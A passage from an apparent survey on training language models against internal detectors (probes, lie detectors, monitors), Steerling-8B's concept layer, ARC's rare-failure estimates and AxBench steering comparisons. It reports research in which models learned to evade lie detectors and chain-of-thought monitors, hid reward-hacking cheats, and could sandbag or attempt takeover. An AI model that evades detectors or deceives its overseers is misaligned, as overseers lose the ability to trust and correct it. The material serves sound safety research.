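Ustaomeroglu and Qu train a model with a penalty on 20 features read from its own activations. Such readings can also serve as a reward. To stop a model from making up facts, a developer could reward answers that a probe rates as true, which is faster and cheaper than checking every claim with a web search. Another advantage, according to *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025), is that a probe can reward a good internal process as well as a good output.

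They also raise the common objection that a model trained on a detector may learn to fool it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, under which measures tend to stop being good measures once they become targets. The risk depends partly on how the detector's score reaches the model.

### Three arrangements

Let s(h) be a detector's score for an activation h, with higher scores meaning more of something unwanted. The most direct arrangement adds the score to the loss:

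loss = task loss + λ · s(h)

Training then calculates a gradient through the detector. For a linear probe with s(h) = w · h, the gradient with respect to h is w. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 2.5), the score is 5.0, and moving h by one unit against w lowers it to 4.0. If the rest of the model relies on that direction to produce the bad behaviour, the behaviour changes too. Otherwise only the score changes, but the penalty falls by the same amount.

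In the second arrangement, the score is only a reward, as in the reward shaping described earlier. The model writes several completions for a prompt, and training updates it in the direction

average of A · ∇ log p(y|x)

where A is a completion's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. If four completions earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. The detector supplies only a number. Training never calculates which change in the activations would alter that number, although the activations do shift as the model learns to write differently.

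When a detector's output is used as a reward, the developer also has to choose which model's activations it reads. The detector can read the model being trained, or a frozen copy of the original model that processes the same text. With a frozen copy, the score depends only on the text, so the model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. This makes the detector quite close to an ordinary reward model. A commenter on Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that a reward model with a linear output is basically a probe on the last layer.

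The third arrangement, which a developer can combine with either of the others, retrains the detector as the model changes, for instance every 100 steps. Retraining lets the detector find the concept again if the model starts to represent it differently, a change that may leave a fixed detector out of date. But it also puts training pressure on every direction from which a simple detector could read the concept, instead of just one. Nanda finds this more worrying than using a frozen probe. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one that works, but repeated retraining might produce a model that no probe can read.

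| Arrangement | What can improve the score | Pressure on the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient through the detector | Different activations or different text | Strong, and aimed at this exact detector |
| Reward, detector reads the model in training | Different text, or activations that shift along with it | Indirect |
| Reward, detector reads a frozen copy | Different text only | Indirect, and only through text that the detector misjudges |
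| Either method, with a retrained detector | As above | Spread over all detectors of the same kind |

### Features as Rewards

The best-known use of a frozen copy is in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work at Goodfire, wanted Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to hallucinate less. They gave it questions from a set of about 20,000 that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, picked out the claims in the answers and marked each as supported or hallucinated. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce these judgements. One probe finds claims in the text, and another estimates the probability that a claim is hallucinated.

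When the second probe flags a claim, a separate prompt asks the model to maintain, retract or correct it. A retraction admits that the claim may be wrong, and a correction replaces it. Two further probes grade these responses, one for each kind. The reward is a product:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma judges readability and relevance by reading the text. A readable correction with a relevance of 0.9 and a probe score of 0.6 would earn 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Gibberish would earn nothing, even if the probe gave it 0.95. During the 360 training steps, the reward probes read only the frozen copy.

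Hallucinations fell by 58%, but that figure describes the trained model with the probes still running and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Prasad and colleagues split it into three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own.
- 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
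- 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no training, already achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. The 10% is therefore the relevant figure for a developer who wants a model that behaves better without a detector attached. That improvement seems real, since the trained model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6) and so hadn't just become more cautious. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

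The detector also caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Gemini graded these results with the same prompts and tools that produced the training labels, so the grades may share some of the labels' errors, though the researchers checked many by hand.

The clearest advantage is low cost. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. When the researchers used each method to choose among 256 attempts, the probes also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than asking Gemma to grade its own corrections in words. Gemma's activations therefore held information about its mistakes that it didn't use when asked. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, suggests some reasons. The model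 may not be sure that the task calls for facts rather than fiction, earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, or the parts of the model that check a fact may have little influence on the parts that state it.

The probes still worked after training. In the one run that tested this, the reward probes picked equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. The hallucination probe, reading the trained model, was right about 85% of the time when it flagged a claim. This is encouraging, but it is a fairly weak test of whether Goodhart's law applies here. The score never depended on the trained model's activations, so nothing directly rewarded the model for changing how it represented a false claim. The model could also easily be honest by saying that it wasn't sure. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change the result.

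### Lie detectors in preference training

In two studies, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, deliberately made honesty harder. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) imagined a company with two kinds of human labeller. Cheap labellers prefer a plausible lie to the truth because they can't tell it is a lie. Expensive labellers can tell, but the company can't afford to have them check every answer. So the company trains a lie detector on a small set of answers with known labels, and sends the expensive labellers only the answers the detector flags.

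The researchers built 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened lately, and the background facts say that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer. Simulated labellers then valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1, and chose between two answers with probability

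p(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / [exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth)]

This gives 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. The detector had no other role in training.

If a detector catches a share t of lies, the labels favour the lie in 0.12t + 0.73(1 − t) of all pairs. With t = 0.57 that is about 38%, so even with a mediocre detector, a model that can't tell which lies will be caught is better off telling the truth. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, which learns from the fixed pairs, and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own answers and learns from their rewards.

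| Training | Lies the detector catches | Pairs whose labels favour the lie | Deceptive answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 95% | about 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | about 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | about 23% | 15% |

Rewarding a model using a detector can therefore teach it to evade the detector rather than to be honest. Cundy and Gleave found that honesty was more likely when the detector caught over 90% of lies, when training left little room for exploration, as DPO does, and when the penalty for drifting from an honest starting model was strong. Strengthening the penalty drove deception toward zero when the detector caught around 70% of lies, but mattered much less when it caught around 90%. They also recommend checking the finished model with a held-out detector.

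Larger models could have turned out more or less deceptive than smaller ones. Their activations make lies easier to detect, but they also learn more from fewer examples, and so might learn more from the detector's few mistakes. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They let training move every model equally far from its starting point so that they could compare sizes. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the labelling data, the share of answers that were deceptive and unflagged fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was reliable only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies.

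Part of the improvement came from the starting models, since larger ones were less deceptive before reinforcement learning began. In most of the experiments, this affected the final result about as much as the reward model did. A rate of 14% also means that about one answer in seven was still deceptive, in a test where the simulated labellers preferred deceptive answers.

The expensive labellers were unnecessary once the detector existed, because deception stayed at about the same level when a simpler version penalised every flagged answer, true or false. It is harder to do without suitable training data for the detector. Detectors trained on a different dataset flagged more than 30% of truthful answers in the Qwen models when set to catch 90% of lies. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector trained on text from other models flagged more than half of the truthful answers when applied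 to text closer to the model's own. If only 1 answer in 100 were a lie, and a detector caught 90% of lies but flagged 30% of truthful answers, about 97% of its flags would be false alarms.

Developers may have no labelled examples from the task they are training on, so they may need to train detectors on other data. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) did this, using a general deception probe for a coding task, for example. The paper had to drop several of the probe's training sets because they transferred so badly to the others.

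### The case for leaving detectors out

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), by the AI commentator Zvi, gives the best-known version of the objection. Zvi argues that developers should train a model only on its output, not on how it produced that output, because looking at how the output was produced is how they find out that a model is misbehaving. Zvi also cites a 2022 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

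The evidence in Zvi's essay comes from an OpenAI experiment on models that cheated at coding tasks. The monitor read the model's written reasoning, not its activations. A little training against the monitor improved the model without increasing its cheating. After more training, the model still cheated at a fairly high rate, but the monitor no longer detected it.

An invented example shows what a developer stands to lose. Suppose that 20% of training runs produce a good model, and that a detector passes every good model and 5% of bad ones. The developer repeats the training until a model passes. The chance that this model is bad is

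(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 17%

If training against the detector had raised its miss rate to 50%, the chance would be 67%. Keeping a detector out of training still leaves some pressure to evade it. In this example, each bad model has a 5% chance of passing, but repeated attempts select for the ones that do. Zvi similarly argues that any use of a monitor's findings that affects a later model uses up some of the monitor's value.

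Commenters on Nanda's essay argue that if developers train on a model's internals and the bad signs disappear, they have no deeper level left to check. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still check the internals. The commenters also expect companies to use any technique that seems to cure cheating unless someone has already shown that it makes models hide it. They think the company should have to show that it doesn't.

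### Four replies

Nanda replies that every training signal is a proxy. Models also learn to exploit human ratings, which are a proxy for good behaviour, but nobody concludes that developers should stop training on behaviour. Nanda considers it an empirical question whether internals are a better or worse proxy. Internals might also capture things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda adds that the test the critics want to protect barely exists yet, since no current lie detector is trustworthy enough, and that "internals" covers many tools, so others may still work if training breaks a linear probe. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively reaches a similar position, but accepts that training on any proxy also rewards some hidden misbehaviour.

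Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, would have the company use different tools for training and testing. Tools that run during training have to be fast and use little compute, while a test before release can take much longer. So a developer might train with SAEs and test with *activation oracles*, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, or with AI agents that investigate the model at length. McGrath concedes that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so they could all fail together if a model stopped fitting it. McGrath therefore puts more hope in tools that can read a wider range of representations.

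Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Zvi about language models but defends a different design in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Out of compassion, people feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so Byrnes thinks something in the brain reads beliefs and turns them into reward. Beliefs are stored separately from desires and change to make better predictions, while reward changes only desires. A reward set by a detector that reads beliefs therefore doesn't directly change those beliefs.

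Byrnes qualified this a few days later, noting that reward can make the system choose a deceptive plan more often if the plan already exists, the detector misses it, and the system happens to try it. Byrnes still thinks the design is much less obviously doomed than rewarding a language model this way, since reward can't directly create such plans. The analogy isn't wholly reassuring either, because Byrnes doesn't consider human compassion very robust. An ordinary language model also has no separate place for beliefs. Commenters suggest that gradient routing might create one by confining updates from the detector to certain parameters, but nobody in the discussion had tried it.

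Another argument, from July 2026, is that the danger depends on two things: how easily a model could hide the concept from the detector without damaging its own thinking, and how strongly training favours the behaviour behind the concept. A model needs to represent which drugs are dangerous to reason well about medicine, but it may not need such a clear representation of "I am being deceptive". So a developer who trains on a detector should have a reason to expect the features it reads to survive training better than the misbehaviour does. According to the same argument, most people who train on detectors probably have no such reason.

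### What the experiments support

Training on a detector does not always ruin it, contrary to the blanket version of the critics' claim. Goodfire's result is one example. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites another study, in which a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable afterwards, even though training had used its score, as long as no gradient passed through it. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers gave a model coding problems with a loophole that let it cheat. A penalty based on a probe stopped the cheating in every run, although the probe was only about 80% accurate, and it did better than a detector designed to be right 90% of the time. The researchers saw signs of evasion in a minority of runs.

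A probe that accurately rates existing answers may not accurately rate the answers a model writes once the probe is part of its reward. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles and found a probe that could tell almost perfectly which solutions were correct. Performance collapsed when the probe was added to the reward. The result is a useful warning, though it comes from a student project on models with only 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

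Nanda's guess about retraining has held up less well so far. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared frozen probes with probes updated throughout training, using the probes as the only training signal for alignment. The updated probes changed the model's behaviour without making it less useful, and a linear probe could still read the property in question afterwards. But Nanda's concern was about what happens eventually, so longer training could still bear it out.

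The July argument fits the pattern of results better than either side's general position. Gupta and Jenner, whose work Hollinsworth and colleagues describe, optimised models to keep a target behaviour while lowering a detector's score. The models could earn their reward only by evading the detector, and they learned to do so. In the hallucination work, by contrast, admitting uncertainty was easy and well rewarded, and the probes kept working. The lie-detector studies fall in between. Telling the truth earned a decent reward but an undetected lie earned more, so the outcome depended on how often the detector caught a lie and how far the model could drift. Taufeeque and colleagues found something similar when they put a probe directly in the reward. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, a heavy enough penalty for triggering the probe or for drifting prevented the problem.

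The critics' proposal also has a weakness, because a detector can fail even if no one trains against it. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on a coding task where cheating earned reward. In runs with no detector in the reward, general deception probes worked much worse after training, even when the researchers refitted them to the trained model. A probe built for that kind of cheating still worked. *Honesty Is a Race* cites another study in which reinforcement learning left a concept as readable as before but rotated its direction, so a probe fitted before training might miss the concept even though a new probe would find it. Developers who keep a detector out of training would therefore still have to check that it works afterwards.

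### A measurement that would settle more of it

If researchers report only how much bad behaviour escapes detection, both sides can cite the same result as support. Suppose a model deceives in 40 of 100 answers and a held-out detector misses 4 of those. After training with a different detector in the reward, the model deceives in 10 of 100 answers and the held-out detector misses 5 of them. Users receive a quarter as many deceptive answers, but the held-out detector's miss rate has risen from 10% to 50%, so its failure to flag an answer is much weaker evidence that the answer is honest. The FAR.AI studies mainly track the number of unflagged deceptive answers, which in this example rises only from 4 to 5.

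The miss rate on deceptive answers is the more informative figure for this dispute. To measure it, researchers would need to know independently which answers are deceptive, for instance by planting the bad behaviour or by using questions whose background facts settle the matter. They would train the same model under each of the three arrangements, and also with no detector in the reward, because detectors can degrade even when they aren't part of the reward. Training would have to continue long enough for slow changes to appear. They would then test every model with several kinds of held-out detector, all set to the same false-alarm rate.

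If the miss rate rose for every kind of detector, and by more than in the run trained without a detector, the critics would be right and McGrath's division of tools would fail. If it rose only for detectors similar to the one used in training, the division would work, and the results would show how different the tools have to be. If it rose most with a retrained detector, Nanda's worry would be justified. Existing tests cover only part of this. Prasad and colleagues tested the finished model with the same probes they had used in training. Hollinsworth and colleagues refitted the same kind of probe to their finished models and found the same rates of undetected deception.

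## Models and estimates designed to be explained from the start

Developers trained nearly all the models described so far without considering whether anyone could explain them, so researchers have had to look for explanations after training. Researchers usually find only part of what matters. For instance, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 features, and the bad behaviour came back through other features.

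The company Guide Labs has responded to this problem by training language models with an explanation built into their last step. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, instead wants explanations complete enough for a computer to calculate how often a model will do something terrible, even if no person can read them.

### A layer of named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It is a *diffusion* language model, meaning that it starts with a block of blank tokens and fills them in over several steps. Between its last layer and its output is a *concept module*, which splits each activation h into three parts:

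h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,700 named concepts, and u is a similar sum for about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The residual ε is whatever those two sums leave out. The output step is linear, so each part adds a separate amount to the score of every possible token.

Suppose the token "fuse" scores 5.0, of which a "pyrotechnics" concept contributes 3.6, unnamed concepts 1.0 and the residual 0.4. Removing the pyrotechnics concept would divide the odds of "fuse", relative to a token that the concept doesn't affect, by e³·⁶, or about 37.

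This sum is exact for any model and any set of vectors, because ε is the remainder. How well it explains the model depends on how small training makes ε and whether the names are right.

The names are generated automatically. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, a program grouped the tags into concepts, and a second model used those concepts to label the whole training set. To check the names, the researchers showed people the most characteristic words for each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they judged them incoherent. In a second round, people rated the automatic names somewhat higher than human-written ones.

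Training then adds three terms to the usual loss for predicting text:

- The *concept loss* rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts. A label shows only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once. If the model gives a concept weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
- The *reconstruction loss* trains the unnamed concepts to account for whatever the named ones leave over, which shrinks the residual.
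- The *independence loss* penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts, so that they don't carry the same information.

Training also randomly drops out part of the residual to discourage the model from relying on it. A concept labelled "sports" could also come to carry hidden information about, say, gender. To limit this, the researchers often gave the output step the correct labels instead of the model's predictions early in training, then phased this out.

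### Tracing an output

For any passage that Steerling-8B writes, a developer can look for its origins in the prompt, the concepts and the training data.

A program traces the passage to the prompt by moving each prompt token gradually from a blank to its real value and adding up the effect on the output. Blanks appeared throughout Steerling-8B's training, so this method should be less misleading than other ways of altering a prompt. The program traces the passage to concepts by adding up each concept's contribution over the passage's tokens.

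The link to training data is much weaker. The program searches 11 billion training passages for those most similar to the output, but Madsen and colleagues say that similarity doesn't establish influence. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), a post for a wider audience, describes the matches less carefully, as the sources that shaped the output. In one of its examples, the match for the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president" is a page about Abraham Lincoln, which is on a similar subject but probably didn't teach the model about Obama.

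### How much passes through the unnamed part

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. Madsen and colleagues give 87.6% for the later base model and 89.3% after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example conversations. These figures count named and unnamed concepts together, so they don't show how much of the output comes from the named concepts, which people can read. A model with 80% from named concepts and 9% from unnamed ones would get the same score as a model with those shares reversed. The final design allows up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones to be active at a time.

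Guide Labs has since found meanings for some of the unnamed concepts, including British spelling, typographic errors and broken Unicode (*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, 2026). But it named these concepts after training, so the names could be plausible but wrong, as with SAE features.

The residual isn't negligible either. The announcement reports that removing it from the finished model only slightly affects several benchmarks, but when the researchers trained without one, the model lost enough ability that they kept the residual.

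A more basic limit is that the module comes after all the ordinary layers. It can show that a concept was active but not why, because those layers are as opaque as any other model's. Most of the named concepts are also topics, and a list of topics might have looked nearly the same for o3's two pyrogen prompts, although o3 answered one and refused the other.

### Turning a concept up or down

To strengthen a concept, the program adds the concept's vector to the activations in the later layers, as in ordinary steering. To suppress it, the program subtracts the vector and also lowers the scores of tokens the concept makes more likely. It leaves other tokens alone because simple subtraction had side effects. For example, suppressing a concept for academic publishing made the unrelated words "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely.

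Steering did not work well at first, even though the model already uses these vectors to write. Madsen and colleagues tested 72 random concepts on the model after pretraining. A language model scored the presence of the concept and the quality of the text, each from 0 to 2. Steering scored 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The researchers then trained the model to respond to steering, which raised its scores to 1.25 and 1.06. Even after this training, steering produced clearly worse text than prompting had, though it expressed the concept more strongly.

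In *Alignment Without Retraining*, Guide Labs tested two ways to steer a model away from harmful answers, using harmful prompts from WildGuard on subjects such as weapons and self-harm. One suppressed the concepts behind the harmful answer. The other recorded the pattern of concepts in the reply "I cannot help with that" and imposed it on the model. Harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%, a larger effect than Guide Labs got by fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 corrective examples.

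This is a reduction, but 29% is still high, and the comparison involves two different models. The post also reports no test on harmless prompts. Imposing the pattern of a refusal would presumably make the model refuse those too, unless the developer imposed it only under certain conditions. The resulting completion is also a bare refusal, which is the least useful kind of benign completion.

### What the design costs

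| Model | Average on seven benchmarks, base model | Average on six benchmarks, instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute as Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B scores about 11% below their average as a base model, and the gap is about 26% after instruction tuning. The table shows that the design can produce a working model, but because all the comparison models are several generations old, it gives little evidence about whether the design could match a current one.

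The table can't separate the performance lost to the concept module from the performance lost to less training. To isolate the module's effect, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, both diffusion models and ordinary ones that write from left to right. They conclude that the module lowers performance by a small amount that stays the same as scale increases. Its share of the parameters does shrink, from about 89% in the smallest models to 4% in Steerling-8B. As compute increased, the models also detected concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual.

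The compute budgets listed for the small models span a factor of about 17 without the module and 31 with it, although the paper describes the result as holding across three orders of magnitude. The range is much wider only if it includes Steerling-8B, which has no twin without the module. The fit predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well (2.61, compared with an actual 2.72). But instruction tuning nearly doubled the full-size model's independence loss, from 1.55 to 2.86, so its named and unnamed parts overlapped more.

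Guide Labs, which built the model and sells the approach, produced all of this evidence. It has published the weights, so outsiders could run the missing tests, starting with over-refusal and the share of each output that passes through named concepts.

### Why sampling misses rare failures

An exact breakdown of one harmful completion gives a developer no estimate of how many others the model would write. Developers usually estimate this by sampling, which works badly for rare events.

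Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, and its developer tests it on 10,000 random inputs. The chance of seeing no catastrophe at all is

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A perfectly safe model would give the same result. At the usual 95% confidence, zero failures in n tests rules out only failure rates above about 3/n, which here is one in 3,300. If the model handled 100 million requests a day, it would fail about 100 times a day, or once per million requests. Training is limited in the same way, because it can't penalise a failure that never occurs in the samples. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test is a worse problem, because more tests wouldn't help.

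Suppose someone could work out from the model's weights that the catastrophe requires three internal conditions, each holding on one input in 100. If the conditions are independent, the probability is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, and it can be calculated without waiting for a failure. But training may have linked the conditions, and a good estimate depends on knowing about such links. If the third condition always holds when the first two do, the true rate is one in 10,000.

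### ARC's plan

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by an ARC researcher in June 2026, sets out ARC's plan to record links of this kind, or "structure", as training adds them to the model. An estimator would use that record and a description of the inputs the model will receive to calculate the probability of catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate.

ARC watches training because the finished weights may be impossible to decipher. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like that, studying them after training would be hopeless, but someone who had followed each step of training might still know what they contained.

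The estimates have to be *mechanistic*, which for ARC means never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. ARC's example is estimating whether numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd count, and the goal is to estimate the average score. Suppose a check of 1,000 numbers finds 520 even counts and 480 odd ones, for a total score of 40. Sampling assumes the remaining numbers follow the same pattern, so its estimate is 40/1,000 = 0.04. The mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and uses the 1,000 results as evidence about only those 1,000 numbers, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

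That estimate could be badly wrong if the starting assumptions are wrong. ARC conjectures that whenever such an estimate fails, some structure explains the failure, and adding that structure will correct the estimate.

Nobody would read these explanations. The announcement *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) discusses a chess program that sometimes deliberately plays badly. The estimator would give a lower probability of winning in those games, without ever stating that the program wasn't trying. Similarly, when a model begins an attempt to take control, the estimated probability that an investigation would find something horrible should jump.

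### What ARC has shown so far

ARC's main success is an algorithm for untrained multilayer perceptrons with random weights. It estimates a network's average output over random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. The algorithm calculates the mean, spread and finer statistics of the activations at one layer, uses them to calculate those of the next, and continues to the output.

Trained networks are harder because they contain structure. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, its collection of tiny trained models, would be a huge milestone. One AlgZoo model that is still only partly understood has 432 parameters, while Steerling-8B has nearly 20 million times as many. A commenter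 reports calculating the AlgZoo model's accuracy exactly from its weights, but hasn't published the code.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations very likely exist for everything a network does, but that there is a less than even chance that finding them is practical. If the plan is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

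### Objections to the plan

The most detailed criticism is *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* by Matolcsi (2025), a former ARC researcher. A model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because that is the usual order in its training data, and nothing inside the model explains the fact any further. Any explanation of the model has to include some facts like this as given. But if that fact can be taken as given, "the model behaves well when asked to" might be too, and then the explanation would not reveal a model that was only pretending.

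Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now separates facts about the world, which the estimator may learn from data, from facts about computation, which it has to derive. The estimator should also prefer simple facts, and "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. The answer is reasonable, but ARC hasn't tested it and has done little work on real data.

A researcher at ARC, replying to Matolcsi, worries that very small estimates will get "lost in the noise". In the example above, an estimator accurate to within one in 1,000 couldn't tell a safe model from one that fails once in a million inputs, so training against its estimates would mostly respond to the estimator's errors. This problem seems to show how hard the plan is better than any philosophical objection does, because catastrophic failures are the ones that have to be rare.

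Commenters on *Returning to ARC* ask why a model that learns to game behavioural tests wouldn't also learn to game the estimator, a familiar risk of training on a model's internals. Christiano answers that a model can control how it behaves in training, but a good estimate would also cover how it would behave elsewhere. His answer holds only if the explanation is nearly complete. Other commenters ask whether the method could handle models that keep learning after release, and warn that compact explanations of how a model thinks could help people build more powerful ones.

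Another commenter argues that no amount of detail about a computation can settle what counts as aligned, since that depends on what people wanted and on what happens in the world. ARC concedes part of this, and its researcher calls the choice of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the plan. Defining a catastrophe as whatever people would find horrible after investigating avoids some of the difficulty, but Christiano points out that this definition wouldn't cover a takeover that investigators failed to notice.

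## Comparison with methods that do not look inside the model

Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B for steering, but describing a concept in the prompt still produced better text than steering the model with that concept. Prompting takes little effort and requires no access to a model's internals. Ordinary fine-tuning requires access to the weights but no understanding of them. An explanation is therefore worth the effort only if it adds something beyond what a developer can achieve with prompting, fine-tuning and better training data.

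### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its 500 concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features for these models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that expressed it, and 72 of Gemma's responses to ordinary instructions served as counterexamples.

Each method then had to make Gemma work the concept into its answers to everyday requests. If the concept was the Golden Gate Bridge, the answer had to mention the bridge and still do what the user asked. For the prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction about the concept, which the researchers put before the request. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths on ten requests per concept, using five of the requests to choose the best strength and the other five to score it.

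A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for following the request (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method gains nothing by mentioning the bridge in gibberish.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The last column of the table gives the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.50.

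| Method | Steering, Gemma 2 2B | Steering, Gemma 2 9B | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns an edit to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 concepts only | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added parameters) | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
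| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Prompting tied with the best fine-tuning method on the smaller model and far outperformed every other method on the larger one. Both models date from 2024. Newer models follow instructions much better, so rerunning the comparison on them would probably favour prompting even more.

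An answer that gets no zeros on the three criteria scores at least 1, so the SAE average of 0.17 means that at most about one in six answers included the concept, followed the request and was readable, even by the judge's lowest passing mark.

Good detection did not lead to good steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but nearly the worst at steering. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose SAE features, detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but steering didn't improve. Detection may not even require looking inside the model. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.91, although it probably benefited from telltale words in text written by a language model.

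ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, also steers by adding a vector, but it did much better than the other methods of that kind. The method that trained a vector only for its effect on the output scored worst at steering, with 0.03. The researchers suggest that training one vector to both detect and steer may be the key. The training data for one concept cost less than a cent. By contrast, training the full collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 took more than a fifth of the computing power that went into GPT-3, though SAEs also cover concepts that nobody has listed.

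The SAEs were at a disadvantage because the automatic descriptions of their features were often shallow or about single words. Wu and colleagues say that these descriptions partly explain the SAEs' poor scores.

AxBench also leaves out much of what matters for safe completions. It tests whether a method can put a named concept into a text, whereas a safety developer often wants to keep something out while a user tries to get it in. A user can try to talk the model out of following an instruction in a prompt, but steering is not clearly more resistant to such users, because it often weakened refusal under attack in the studies of its side effects.

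### The case for better-chosen features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that AxBench had judged SAEs by badly labelled features. They labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag each post with its subject. A feature became a candidate for the label "baseball" if it was active on many tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and on few in other posts. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and tags with fewer than 50 posts, then kept the 50 best matches.

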